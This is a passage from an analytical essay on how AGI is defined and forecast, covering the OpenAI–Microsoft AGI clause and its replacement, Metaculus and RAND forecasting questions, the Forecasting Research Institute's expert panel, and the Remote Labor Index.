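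A milestone meant for early warning would do better to track the particular ability that creates the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI could meet a definition of AGI while remaining far from able to improve itself, or the reverse. Similarly, a system that could break into well-defended networks might be poor at teaching, bookkeeping and most other work. It would then fall short of the Competent level for general systems, and a security team waiting for an announcement of AGI would get no warning.

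## AGI as a term in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A year later the company announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The charter's vague definition was enough to describe a mission, but the partnership needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived, because Microsoft would then lose valuable rights.

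### What the charter leaves open

"Outperform" can refer to ability or to work already done. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might be AGI, most customers couldn't use the model yet, so he must have meant ability.

"Most" is as ambiguous here as in Müller and Bostrom's poll, since it could refer to tasks, working hours or wages. The charter also doesn't specify which workers the machine should be compared with.

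Because the definition counts "economically valuable" work, adoption can change whether machines meet it. Suppose people are paid $1,000 billion a year for all work, and machines outperform them at work worth $600 billion, or 60 percent. Firms adopt the machines, and competition cuts the price of that work by 80 percent, to $120 billion. If nothing else changes, the machines now outperform people at only $120 billion of work out of $520 billion, or 23 percent. The machines met the definition before anyone used them, but no longer meet it because their adoption lowered the price of the work they do. Using the prices of a fixed year would prevent this, as it would for HLMI's cost condition.

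OpenAI has also used a definition with no economic test. On a 2024 version of its website, *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Anyone writing a forecasting question that refers to "OpenAI's definition" therefore has to quote the one they mean.

### The $100 billion threshold

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the companies tried to define the term more precisely. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies. Under its terms, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. According to documents OpenAI had given to investors, that total was about $100 billion.

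The $100 billion figure came from a limit on investors' returns, not from an estimate of what a human-level machine would earn. If that limit had been $50 billion, a machine half as profitable would have counted as AGI.

Profit depends on much besides ability, including prices, the cost of chips and the number of competitors. A system that earns $20 billion a year in profit while no other company can match it would reach $100 billion in five years. If a rival released an equally good system and a price war cut the profit to $2 billion a year, the same system would take fifty years, though it would be just as able. OpenAI could also raise its profits by cutting its research budget, without improving any of its systems.

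The reported wording requires an *ability* to generate the profits, which is easier to meet than having earned them. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to a requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. These details change the verdict on three invented products:

| Product | $100 billion already earned | Able to earn $100 billion | Able to earn it and better than humans at most valuable work |
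|---|---|---|---|
| A system that does nearly all office and manual work, given away free | No | Probably, if its owner charged for it | Probably |
| An advertising program that can do nothing else and earns $100 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| A system as able as the first, sold at cost because of a price war | No | Depends on whether one assumes the price war continues | Depends on the same assumption |

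If only profits already earned count, the advertising program qualifies and the free system never does, however capable it is. Press summaries that shorten the clause to "$100 billion in profit" suggest this reading. The free system could qualify under The Information's wording, and the advertising program would not qualify under The Decoder's account.

The choice between counting profits earned and counting the ability to earn them could also move the date by years. At the time of the reports, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Even if it had made a profit of $20 billion every year from then on, the total would not have reached $100 billion until the end of 2033. Its systems might have been able to earn that much well before then.

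A profit threshold is a poor measure of intelligence, but it can make sense in a contract because profits are easier to verify than whether a machine outperforms people at most work. OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI, and until October 2025 its board alone could make that decision, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. A profit test made it harder for the board to declare AGI just to end Microsoft's rights, and it let Microsoft keep those rights until the technology could earn enough to pay what OpenAI had promised. But the reported wording made the test harder to verify, because nobody can audit profits that a system has not yet earned. OpenAI could have based its case on sales projections, and Microsoft could have disputed them.

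### The expert panel

In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not specify the definition the panel would apply or who would choose its members. In February 2026 the companies jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but it is unclear whether that definition still included the profit threshold. If it did, the panel would have had to assess a business forecast as well as the machine's capabilities.

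The panel's work began only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could block a premature declaration but could not make OpenAI declare AGI on time, or at all. Microsoft had little reason to press for a declaration, since verification would have ended OpenAI's payments to it.

The new agreement also made Microsoft's rights depend less on AGI. Microsoft would now keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would still end once AGI was verified, or after 2030 if that came first.

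### Dates instead of AGI

Six months later the companies amended the agreement again. The table compares the October terms with the ones that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
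| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through other companies' clouds | Access for software developers only through Microsoft's Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Allowed for all products, though they normally reach Azure first |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft's business, both inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. The announcement did not mention AGI or the panel, but Brockman later confirmed that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

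With billions of dollars at stake, OpenAI and Microsoft tried using a profit threshold and a panel of experts to determine when AGI had been reached, then replaced AGI in the contract with calendar dates and a cap on payments. Dates and a cap are much easier to enforce, and OpenAI presented the "greater predictability" of the new terms as a benefit to both sides. The companies may also have had other reasons for the change, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through more cloud providers.

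### The "AGI era"

On September 3, 2026, Brockman ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." A reporter had asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Brockman personally thought that OpenAI had reached AGI, but the company did not officially call Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

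These remarks did not affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft, because under the April terms the payments continue whatever OpenAI builds. The remarks would probably have had no direct effect under the October terms either, because Brockman was giving a personal opinion and even a formal declaration would have needed the panel's approval. But they might have been riskier then, since either company could have quoted them in a dispute over whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

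The launch did not show that Astra met the charter's definition. OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks, GDPval, covers 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra in the announcement or the accompanying safety report. A high score would not have shown that Astra met the definition, because GDPval uses short, separate tasks instead of whole jobs that last for months. The missing result doesn't show that Astra fell short, either.

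The results OpenAI did publish are hard to compare with the charter. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps, up from 13.3 percent for its predecessor. Without a score for human workers, this improvement doesn't show whether Astra outperforms them. Another test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said the higher score was not proof of AGI because, unlike the real world, the games have fixed rules.

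### Forecasting a declaration

After April 2026, declaring AGI could no longer reduce OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, but the company had other reasons to talk about AGI. In June it confirmed that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. On the same day, Altman named "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth as one of the company's three big goals, Fortune (2026) reported. Less than three months later, days before the Astra launch, he called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* presents the planned share sale as commercial context for Brockman's "AGI era". The timing can't establish Brockman's motives, and he may simply have been right about Astra.

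Someone who forecasts whether a company will declare AGI has to predict these incentives as well as the technology. Let *a* be the chance that the company has a system that meets the definition by the deadline, *d*<sub>1</sub> the chance that it declares AGI if it has one, and *d*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it declares AGI if it doesn't. The chance of a declaration is

*P*(declaration) = *a* × *d*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*) × *d*<sub>0</sub>.

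The table uses invented figures, with *a* at 40 percent throughout. In the second row, a declaration counts only if a panel verifies it, and the panel accepts 90 percent of correct declarations and 10 percent of mistaken ones.

| Situation | Declaration if the system exists | Declaration if it doesn't | Overall chance of a declaration | Chance that the system exists, given a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
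| Declaring AGI ends large payments, and nobody checks | 90% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Declaring AGI ends large payments, but a panel must agree | 81% | 4% | 35% | 93% |
| Declaring AGI has no effect on payments | 50% | 10% | 26% | 77% |

The forecast for a declaration ranges from 26 to 60 percent, even though the forecast for the technology stays the same. If a contract is rewritten while a question is open, as happened twice between October 2025 and April 2026, forecasters should change their answers even if they have learned nothing about AI. A declaration is also much better evidence of AGI when a panel has checked it. Other forecasting questions that resolve by declaration depend on incentives in the same way.

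The Astra launch shows how hard it can be to decide whether a company has made a declaration. Suppose the question was "Will OpenAI announce that it has achieved AGI by the end of 2026?" A judge who relied on Axios would have found a headline attributing "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, went further and wrote that, according to the company, Astra likely marked the onset of AGI as the charter defines it. But the launch materials contained no formal statement, so a judge who required one could have resolved the question "no". To avoid this, the question would have to specify whether an executive's personal opinion counts and, if not, what kind of company document does.

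## Questions that must be resolved: Metaculus and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that anyone can join, scores its users on accuracy, so someone has to decide whether and when each event happened. Most people who follow AGI forecasts want to know when machines will be able to do most human work, but a judge cannot observe when such a machine becomes feasible. A judge can observe a test result, a product on sale or a public statement. These happen only if someone decides to run the test, sell the product or make the statement, so forecasters are also predicting those decisions. A question can avoid depending on a company's announcement by naming tests that a machine must pass, but someone still has to run them.

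### The tests on Metaculus

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has been open since January 2020. Its original title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, was more ambitious. To qualify, a system must meet four standards that a typical college-educated person should easily meet.

| Ability | Standard |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots |
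| Common sense | Score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to |
| School mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams |
| Learning a game | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play |

The system must also be "unified". For example, the program that solves the SAT problems should be able to explain its reasoning or describe its progress in the game. This excludes a bundle of specialized programs, though such a bundle could qualify as HLMI.

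A companion question about the first "general" AI system sets harder tests, which only some humans could pass. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold, reproduces the criteria. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can exchange text, images and audio. Given suitable robot hardware, it has to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It also has to score at least 75 percent in every subject of a large academic test and 90 percent on average, and solve on the first attempt 90 percent of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS.

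Both questions ask when such a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". "Devised" is close to the first event in the contract-drafting example, an ability shown once in a laboratory at any cost. Nobody has to sell the system or use it for work. But neither question resolves if a laboratory builds a qualifying system but keeps it secret or never tests it.

The median forecast for the weaker milestone was 2050 in early 2020 and later October 2042, and then moved to January 2026 within about a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The question was still open after January 2026. The table shows two later sets of medians from Metaculus. Where available, the dates by which forecasters saw a 25 and a 75 percent chance are in brackets.

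| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The date for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the date for weakly general AI moved by only six weeks. A date that is already close has less room to move. Forecasters may also have concluded that better AI would do little to make the weaker question resolve sooner, because mostly what remained was for somebody to run the tests.

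### A machine that nobody tests

To settle the question, somebody has to show that one system does all four tasks under the stated conditions, even though systems that win olympiad gold medals can surely do SAT mathematics. Some of the conditions are awkward. Text gathered from the web probably contains more than ten SAT exams, which would exceed the limit on training data, and a commenter on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* pointed out that no developer would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. Another user bet against the milestone because of the video game and the requirement for a unified system.

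*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. In March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, Johnson reports. But those conversations lasted five minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, and Metaculus administrators have said they expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. The Loebner Prize can't provide such a test because the contest last took place in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "ambiguous" about a month after it opened.

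A developer could organize its own test but would have little to gain. Companies train their chatbots to say they are AI and to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge could identify one by asking how to make a chemical weapon and getting a standard refusal. A machine that can multiply ten-digit numbers instantly would also have to hide that ability. Someone would need to build a special version that pretends to be a person, which most paying customers don't want.

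As with a company's declaration of AGI, the forecast depends only partly on whether the machine will exist. A forecaster might think there is a 90 percent chance that machines will have the abilities by the end of 2027 and, if they do, a 40 percent chance that someone will have demonstrated them by then. That forecaster should answer 36 percent. A reader who sees only the 36 percent may mistake it for doubt about the technology.

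Metaculus' original rules accept a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria, so a public demonstration isn't required. This again means relying on a company's word, though about specific tests instead of AGI. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of the author's choice decide by majority vote. The official date is when the developers or others first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so a vote in 2029 could produce a date in 2027.

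Manifold's *AGI When?* goes further in this direction. It resolves to the year in which an AI system exists that is "capable of passing" a high-quality adversarial Turing test. Nobody has to hold the test, so the question comes closer to measuring ability, but whoever resolves it must guess how the test would have gone. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) instead requires a published account of a real test. The conversation must last at least two hours, and both the judges and the human participants must be experts on how AI systems fail. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. These criteria leave little doubt about what would count, but someone has to recruit the experts and hold the test before a machine can pass. In October 2025 the median forecast was May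 2029.

### Passing the tests without being able to hold a job

A system that passed every Metaculus test could still be useless as an employee. The tests are short, apart from the hours of practice on the video game, and the longest conversation lasts two hours. A bookkeeper has to follow a client's affairs for months, notice when an invoice contradicts something from last spring, and remember what the client said about it. A machine that lost track after a day could solve the programming problems and assemble the model car, but it couldn't keep a client's accounts reliably.

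The "general" question could also stay open while office employment changed enormously. A system that did every office job better than people but couldn't control a robot would not meet the question's criteria, because it couldn't assemble the model car.

Traders in *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny play-money market on Manifold, put the chance that the question is too weak at 76 percent. The market's creator will decide by judging whether the AI that resolves the Metaculus question seems general enough to call AGI, so this is mainly a forecast of one person's opinion. Still, it suggests that some people who follow the question closely don't equate passing its tests with being AGI.

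Forecasts on related questions imply much larger changes. Metaculus users expect 39.7 percent of the relevant US population to be employed five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60 percent today. Only 28 people answered, and their range was wide. They may have pictured a machine that can hold a job instead of one that passes the tests. But the forecast would also make sense if AI improved very quickly after passing the tests. Users expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the weaker milestone.

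### A government's announcement

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has been achieved* (2025) depended on an official declaration rather than on tests. The question opened in December 2025 and covered declarations made by 31 July 2026. A minister, agency or official spokesperson had to announce formally that the government, or an organization based in the country, had achieved AGI, and had to use that term.

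Under the rules, an American official's announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have resolved the question "yes", but a French official's announcement that the United States had achieved it would not. Remarks made in a personal capacity don't count, nor do casual ones such as "this is practically AGI".

No definition of AGI applies, however. The question's background note describes several, and mistakenly equates Level 2 of Google DeepMind's framework with an unskilled person, which is Level 1. The mistake can't affect the result, because the question depends on whether a government uses the word. A president could have settled it by declaring that a mediocre chatbot was AGI, while a far more capable system that a government built in secret would not have settled it.

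Company statements also did not count. On September 6, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that he had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Huang's post came five weeks after RAND's deadline. If a US cabinet secretary had formally announced the same thing in July, the question would have resolved "yes", even with no more evidence than Huang gave.

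This makes the question a poor guide to AI, but it may still be useful to a diplomat, because rival countries might react to a declaration whether or not it was true. Forecasters have to consider the government's motives, as they would consider a company's motives for a declaration under a contract. A government might announce AGI early to gain prestige or stay silent to hide a military advantage.

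### The panel's definition

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to keep the threshold tied to work and still produce forecasts that can be scored. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and specialists in AI policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions. Sarma and colleagues think that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise, which is harder with a new sample each time.

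Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel gave dates for AGI, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes. The definition has three parts:

- The AI system is commercially available.
- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform. The comparison uses human performance in 2025.
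- Its inference cost, which is the cost of running it, is at most five times the cost of equivalent human labor.

The middle part sets a demanding standard of ability. In every office occupation, the machine has to beat someone who is better than nine in ten colleagues. The 90 percent threshold for tasks applies to each occupation separately, so failures can't be concentrated in a few of them. A machine that could do every task in a hundred occupations except 4 of a bookkeeper's 30 would fail, because it could do only 87 percent of the bookkeeper's tasks.

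No clause excludes work for which people may want a human, although several of these occupations involve such work. If all 28 of the tasks that O\*NET lists for mental health counselors count as useful and non-physical, the machine can fail at no more than two, because 25 out of 28 is just below 90 percent. Suppose clients open up less to a machine, and this makes it worse than a good counselor at three tasks. The milestone would then not be reached until machines improved at counseling, unless panelists decided, without any instruction, to ignore the advantage of being human.

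The cost limit is loose enough to include machines that few employers would want. In the invented example, the machine that drafts contracts for $5,000 each meets the limit in 2027, when the lawyer charges $1,000. The date of AGI by this definition is therefore a poor guide to when firms would start replacing staff. It does mark when the ability is no longer absurdly expensive, which matters to anyone who would pay extra for speed or for a thousand workers at short notice.

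A footnote in an article announcing the results gives a different definition, which requires a commercial system to outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A machine that beat 95 percent of translators but not the best one would meet the 90th-percentile standard but not this one. The footnote's definition also has no cost limit. Anyone who quotes the panel's dates should include the full definition.

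### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The words "commercially available" make whether a machine counts depend on the developer's decision to sell it. Law firms can't buy the contract machine until 2030, so it doesn't count for its first three years. If the developer kept it for its own lawyers, the machine would never count.

Requiring a sale lets customers and independent researchers test a product instead of taking a company's word about a private model. Without this condition, panelists might have to judge a machine that none of them had seen.

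The drawback is that the milestone can come too late to serve as an early warning, because models don't count if their developers use them only for their own research or consider them too dangerous to release. If companies are more cautious, the milestone arrives later, even if their machines are improving faster.

Partial releases, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra without its strongest cybersecurity functions, are also a problem, because the machine has to qualify in every occupation, and testing networks for weaknesses is an office occupation. If a future system beat the best professionals at everything, but its public version refused most of a security tester's tasks, it would arguably not be AGI until the developer lifted the restriction or until vetted customers counted as a market.

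It is also unclear whether the model itself must be for sale or only its work. A developer might keep its model private but open a law firm that uses it to draft contracts and sells them to anyone. The definition could require that outside organizations be able to buy the system's work, at a published price, on tasks they choose. The law firm would then count for legal work, and researchers could submit test cases.

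In an earlier question, from 2025, Murphy and colleagues used a standard closer to feasibility. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025), the question told respondents to consider "the development of AI capabilities, not adoption". A capability counted once a system had it, whether or not it was sold, provided that the system was reliable and its computing cost was no more than the 2025 salary of a suitable human professional for the same working time.

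### Which baselines are frozen

The 2026 definition fixes the year for human performance but not for human wages.

| Part of the comparison | Fixed to 2025? |
|---|---|
| How well professionals perform | Yes |
| Which occupations and tasks count | Not stated |
| What human labor costs | No |
| What chips and electricity cost | No |

Holding the benchmark at 2025 human performance keeps it from rising as workers get better tools, but hardly anyone recorded how well the 90th-percentile editor worked that year. A panelist judging a machine in 2045 would have to compare it with a memory, and older panelists may remember their own generation as better than it was. Researchers could reduce this problem by collecting samples of professional work now, with enough detail for later judges to grade.

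Occupations that appear after 2025 have no 2025 performance to match, so they presumably do not count. Some workers used AI in 2025, and it is unclear whether the professional in the comparison may use it too.

Leaving wages open causes the same problem as HLMI's cost condition, though the wide margin makes it smaller. When lawyers in the invented example cut their price from $1,000 to $700, the limit for the machine falls from $5,000 to $3,500. A machine that costs $4,000 would then no longer qualify, though one that costs $800 still would. Tying the limit to a 2025 salary, as in the earlier question, would avoid this problem.

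A smaller question is whether "inference cost" means what the owner pays to run the machine or what customers pay to use it. If a lawyer charges $1,000 a contract, a machine that costs its owner $4,000 a contract to run meets the limit, even if the owner charges customers $8,000, eight times the lawyer's price.

### Dates that depend on a condition

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

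These dates leave out the possibility that the event never happens in this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

| By the end of | If most panelists agree before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057 or 2058 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians that may come from different people. Still, a reader who thinks experts give AGI a 50 percent chance by 2050 will be about seven years too early. The Institute's own heading makes this mistake easy, since it gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050" without mentioning the condition or the panelists' agreement.

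The panel's date is also later than the 2042 that Grace's respondents gave for HLMI at the end of 2024, even though HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panel's extra criteria may explain part of this, since a company has to sell the system, the system has to beat excellent professionals, and most panelists have to agree that it does. The panel's makeup may also matter, because more than half of its members are economists and policy specialists, while Grace surveyed AI researchers. The difference from Metaculus is larger still, as the median for its "general" AI question is almost twenty years earlier than the panel's.

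In the same survey, experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 24 percent chance to the level of agriculture and 11 percent to the level above, comparable with the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35 percent chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, compared with roughly 20 percent for agreement on AGI by 2039. The gap may partly result from comparing an average with a figure based on medians. Even so, the two forecasts are compatible, because AI could transform science and industry while still losing to the best human professionals in a few office jobs, or before most panelists were ready to call it AGI.

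One of the panel's short-term forecasts gives some idea of its accuracy. The experts predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, put this figure at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the expected increase had appeared with over seven months left. Like the dates from Grace's surveys, the panel's date for AGI is therefore best read as a record of opinion, in this case from spring 2026.

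### What it means for most panelists to agree

The AGI question resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. This vote replaces a test of every office occupation, which would be impossible to run. Well-informed people can weigh many kinds of evidence, and no single company or government controls the result.

However, panelists need evidence to vote on, and much of it will come from how widely machines are used. Few panelists will have seen a machine tested against the best actuaries, archivists and tax advisers of 2025, but they will notice whether firms rely on one. If regulation keeps a capable system out of most offices, many panelists may doubt that it could do the work, and slow adoption will then delay the milestone even though its official definition doesn't require adoption.

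In 2025, people already disagreed widely about what existing AI could do. An earlier question to the panel included a scenario of "slow" progress by 2030, in which AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee in some homes. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, told Bouchard that some people thought AI had already reached this level. Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. METR's result suggests that this estimate is far too low for the software jobs, but it doesn't cover household robots. If panelists disagree this much about current AI, they may take years to reach a majority on AGI.

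The panel may also no longer exist. The Institute planned to run its monthly surveys until 2028, so someone would have to reassemble the panelists, or choose new ones, to settle a forecast for 2050. A vote in 2090 would need almost entirely new members. To answer the question literally, respondents had to predict who the members would be and how strictly they would read the definition, but most respondents probably just estimated when AGI would arrive.

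### The 2025 error and its correction

The 2025 question had already led to confusion between an event and the panel's opinion of it. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23 percent to choose "rapid" and 28 percent to choose "slow". The original report presented the 23 percent figure as the chance of the rapid scenario.

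Bouchard objected that the report had left out the words "best matching", which matter because reality might fit none of the descriptions well. Bouchard also argued that even the slowest scenario involved so much progress that it might have pulled people's answers upward, and that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate who is forecast to win 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain to win the election, rather than having a 55 percent chance.

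titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. Let *p* be an expert's probability of rapid progress, *h* the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *f* the share who would choose it anyway if it didn't. The share the expert should expect on average is

*v* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

An expert who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and expects 85 percent of the panel to recognize it and 20 percent to see it where it isn't, should answer 35 percent. The formula also works in reverse. Suppose an expert answered 23 percent:

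| Panelists choosing "rapid" if it happens | Panelists choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expert's real probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |

In the first row, the answer equals the probability because the panel is always unanimous and right. In the last row, the expert thinks rapid progress is very unlikely, and almost all of the 23 percent are panelists who would be mistaken.

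The best answer depends on how the organizers score the question. They penalize squared error, so the best answer is the average, which is 35 percent in an example like titotal's. If they penalized absolute error, the best answer would be 20 percent, the share in the more likely case. titotal doubted that many respondents had worked this out while reading a question three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Since nobody knows how each person interpreted the question, the published 23 percent can't be converted into a probability.

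titotal discussed the problem with Murphy and Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, and by early December 2025 the organizers had corrected the wording. The report now gives the figure as the percentage of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. They defended the design of the question. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the organizers can score the forecasts. Karger added that even a stubborn expert, who will call progress rapid whatever happens, can still make a useful prediction of what colleagues will say. He also pointed out that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it concerned only one question out of 18.

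The 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion over vote shares because it asks for the *probability* that more than half of panelists will agree. This is still the probability of an agreement, so an expert who is sure that AGI will exist by 2100 might answer 80 percent because of doubts about the panel.

titotal's remedy for the earlier question was to ask people directly what they believe and then to add questions that can be scored. For AGI, the panel could give one date for when a system with the required ability will exist, whether or not anyone sells it, and another for when most panelists will agree that it is on sale. The first answer could not be scored with any confidence. But if an expert gave 2040 and 2050, readers would know that the ten years between them had nothing to do with how fast machines were improving.

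## Testing feasibility directly: freelance projects and AI research

Before voting on AGI, LEAP's panelists would need evidence of what machines can do in offices that haven't adopted them. Researchers can gather some of this evidence by giving machines a sample of real work and having people judge the results, which doesn't require any company to buy the machines or replace workers with them.

### Real projects, judged against a professional's

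*Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents, programs that can operate a computer by themselves, on 240 freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and added a few dozen projects from elsewhere. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, 3D models and music. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

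The agent receives the brief and the input files, and has to deliver finished work without asking questions. Three evaluators then compare the result with the work of the professional who did the original job, and the majority decides whether it passes. The result passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's work and "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Because the professional's work is the standard, evaluators forgive a small flaw in the agent's result if the original had a similar one.

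The automation rate does not account for cost, but the index also measures "autoflation", the percentage by which the total bill would fall if clients used the cheapest acceptable method for each project. Suppose freelancers charged $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and an agent does the first for $150 and the second for $50 but fails at the third. The automation rate is 67 percent, but the bill falls only from $1,000 to $850, or 15 percent. Counting projects can also overstate the value of the work an agent can do. In the first results, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these made up only 1.2 percent of the total price paid to freelancers.

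Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring, and teamwork, such as project management. They also left out most legal work, for privacy reasons, and work that nobody can evaluate immediately, such as improving a website's search ranking. Only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories remain. These exclusions are practical, unlike the clauses about jurors. The researchers excluded tutoring because it is hard to turn into a standard test, whether or not pupils want a human tutor.

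Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have revealed little. The index therefore omits some work that is easy for AI and some that is probably hard. Suppose an agent scores 41 percent on the index, and can do 90 percent of writing projects and 10 percent of projects that require contact with clients. The table shows how the share of all freelance projects it can do depends on the mix of these three kinds.

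| Projects like those in the index | Writing | Client contact | Share of all projects the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 54% |

### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months

| Result published | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
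| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

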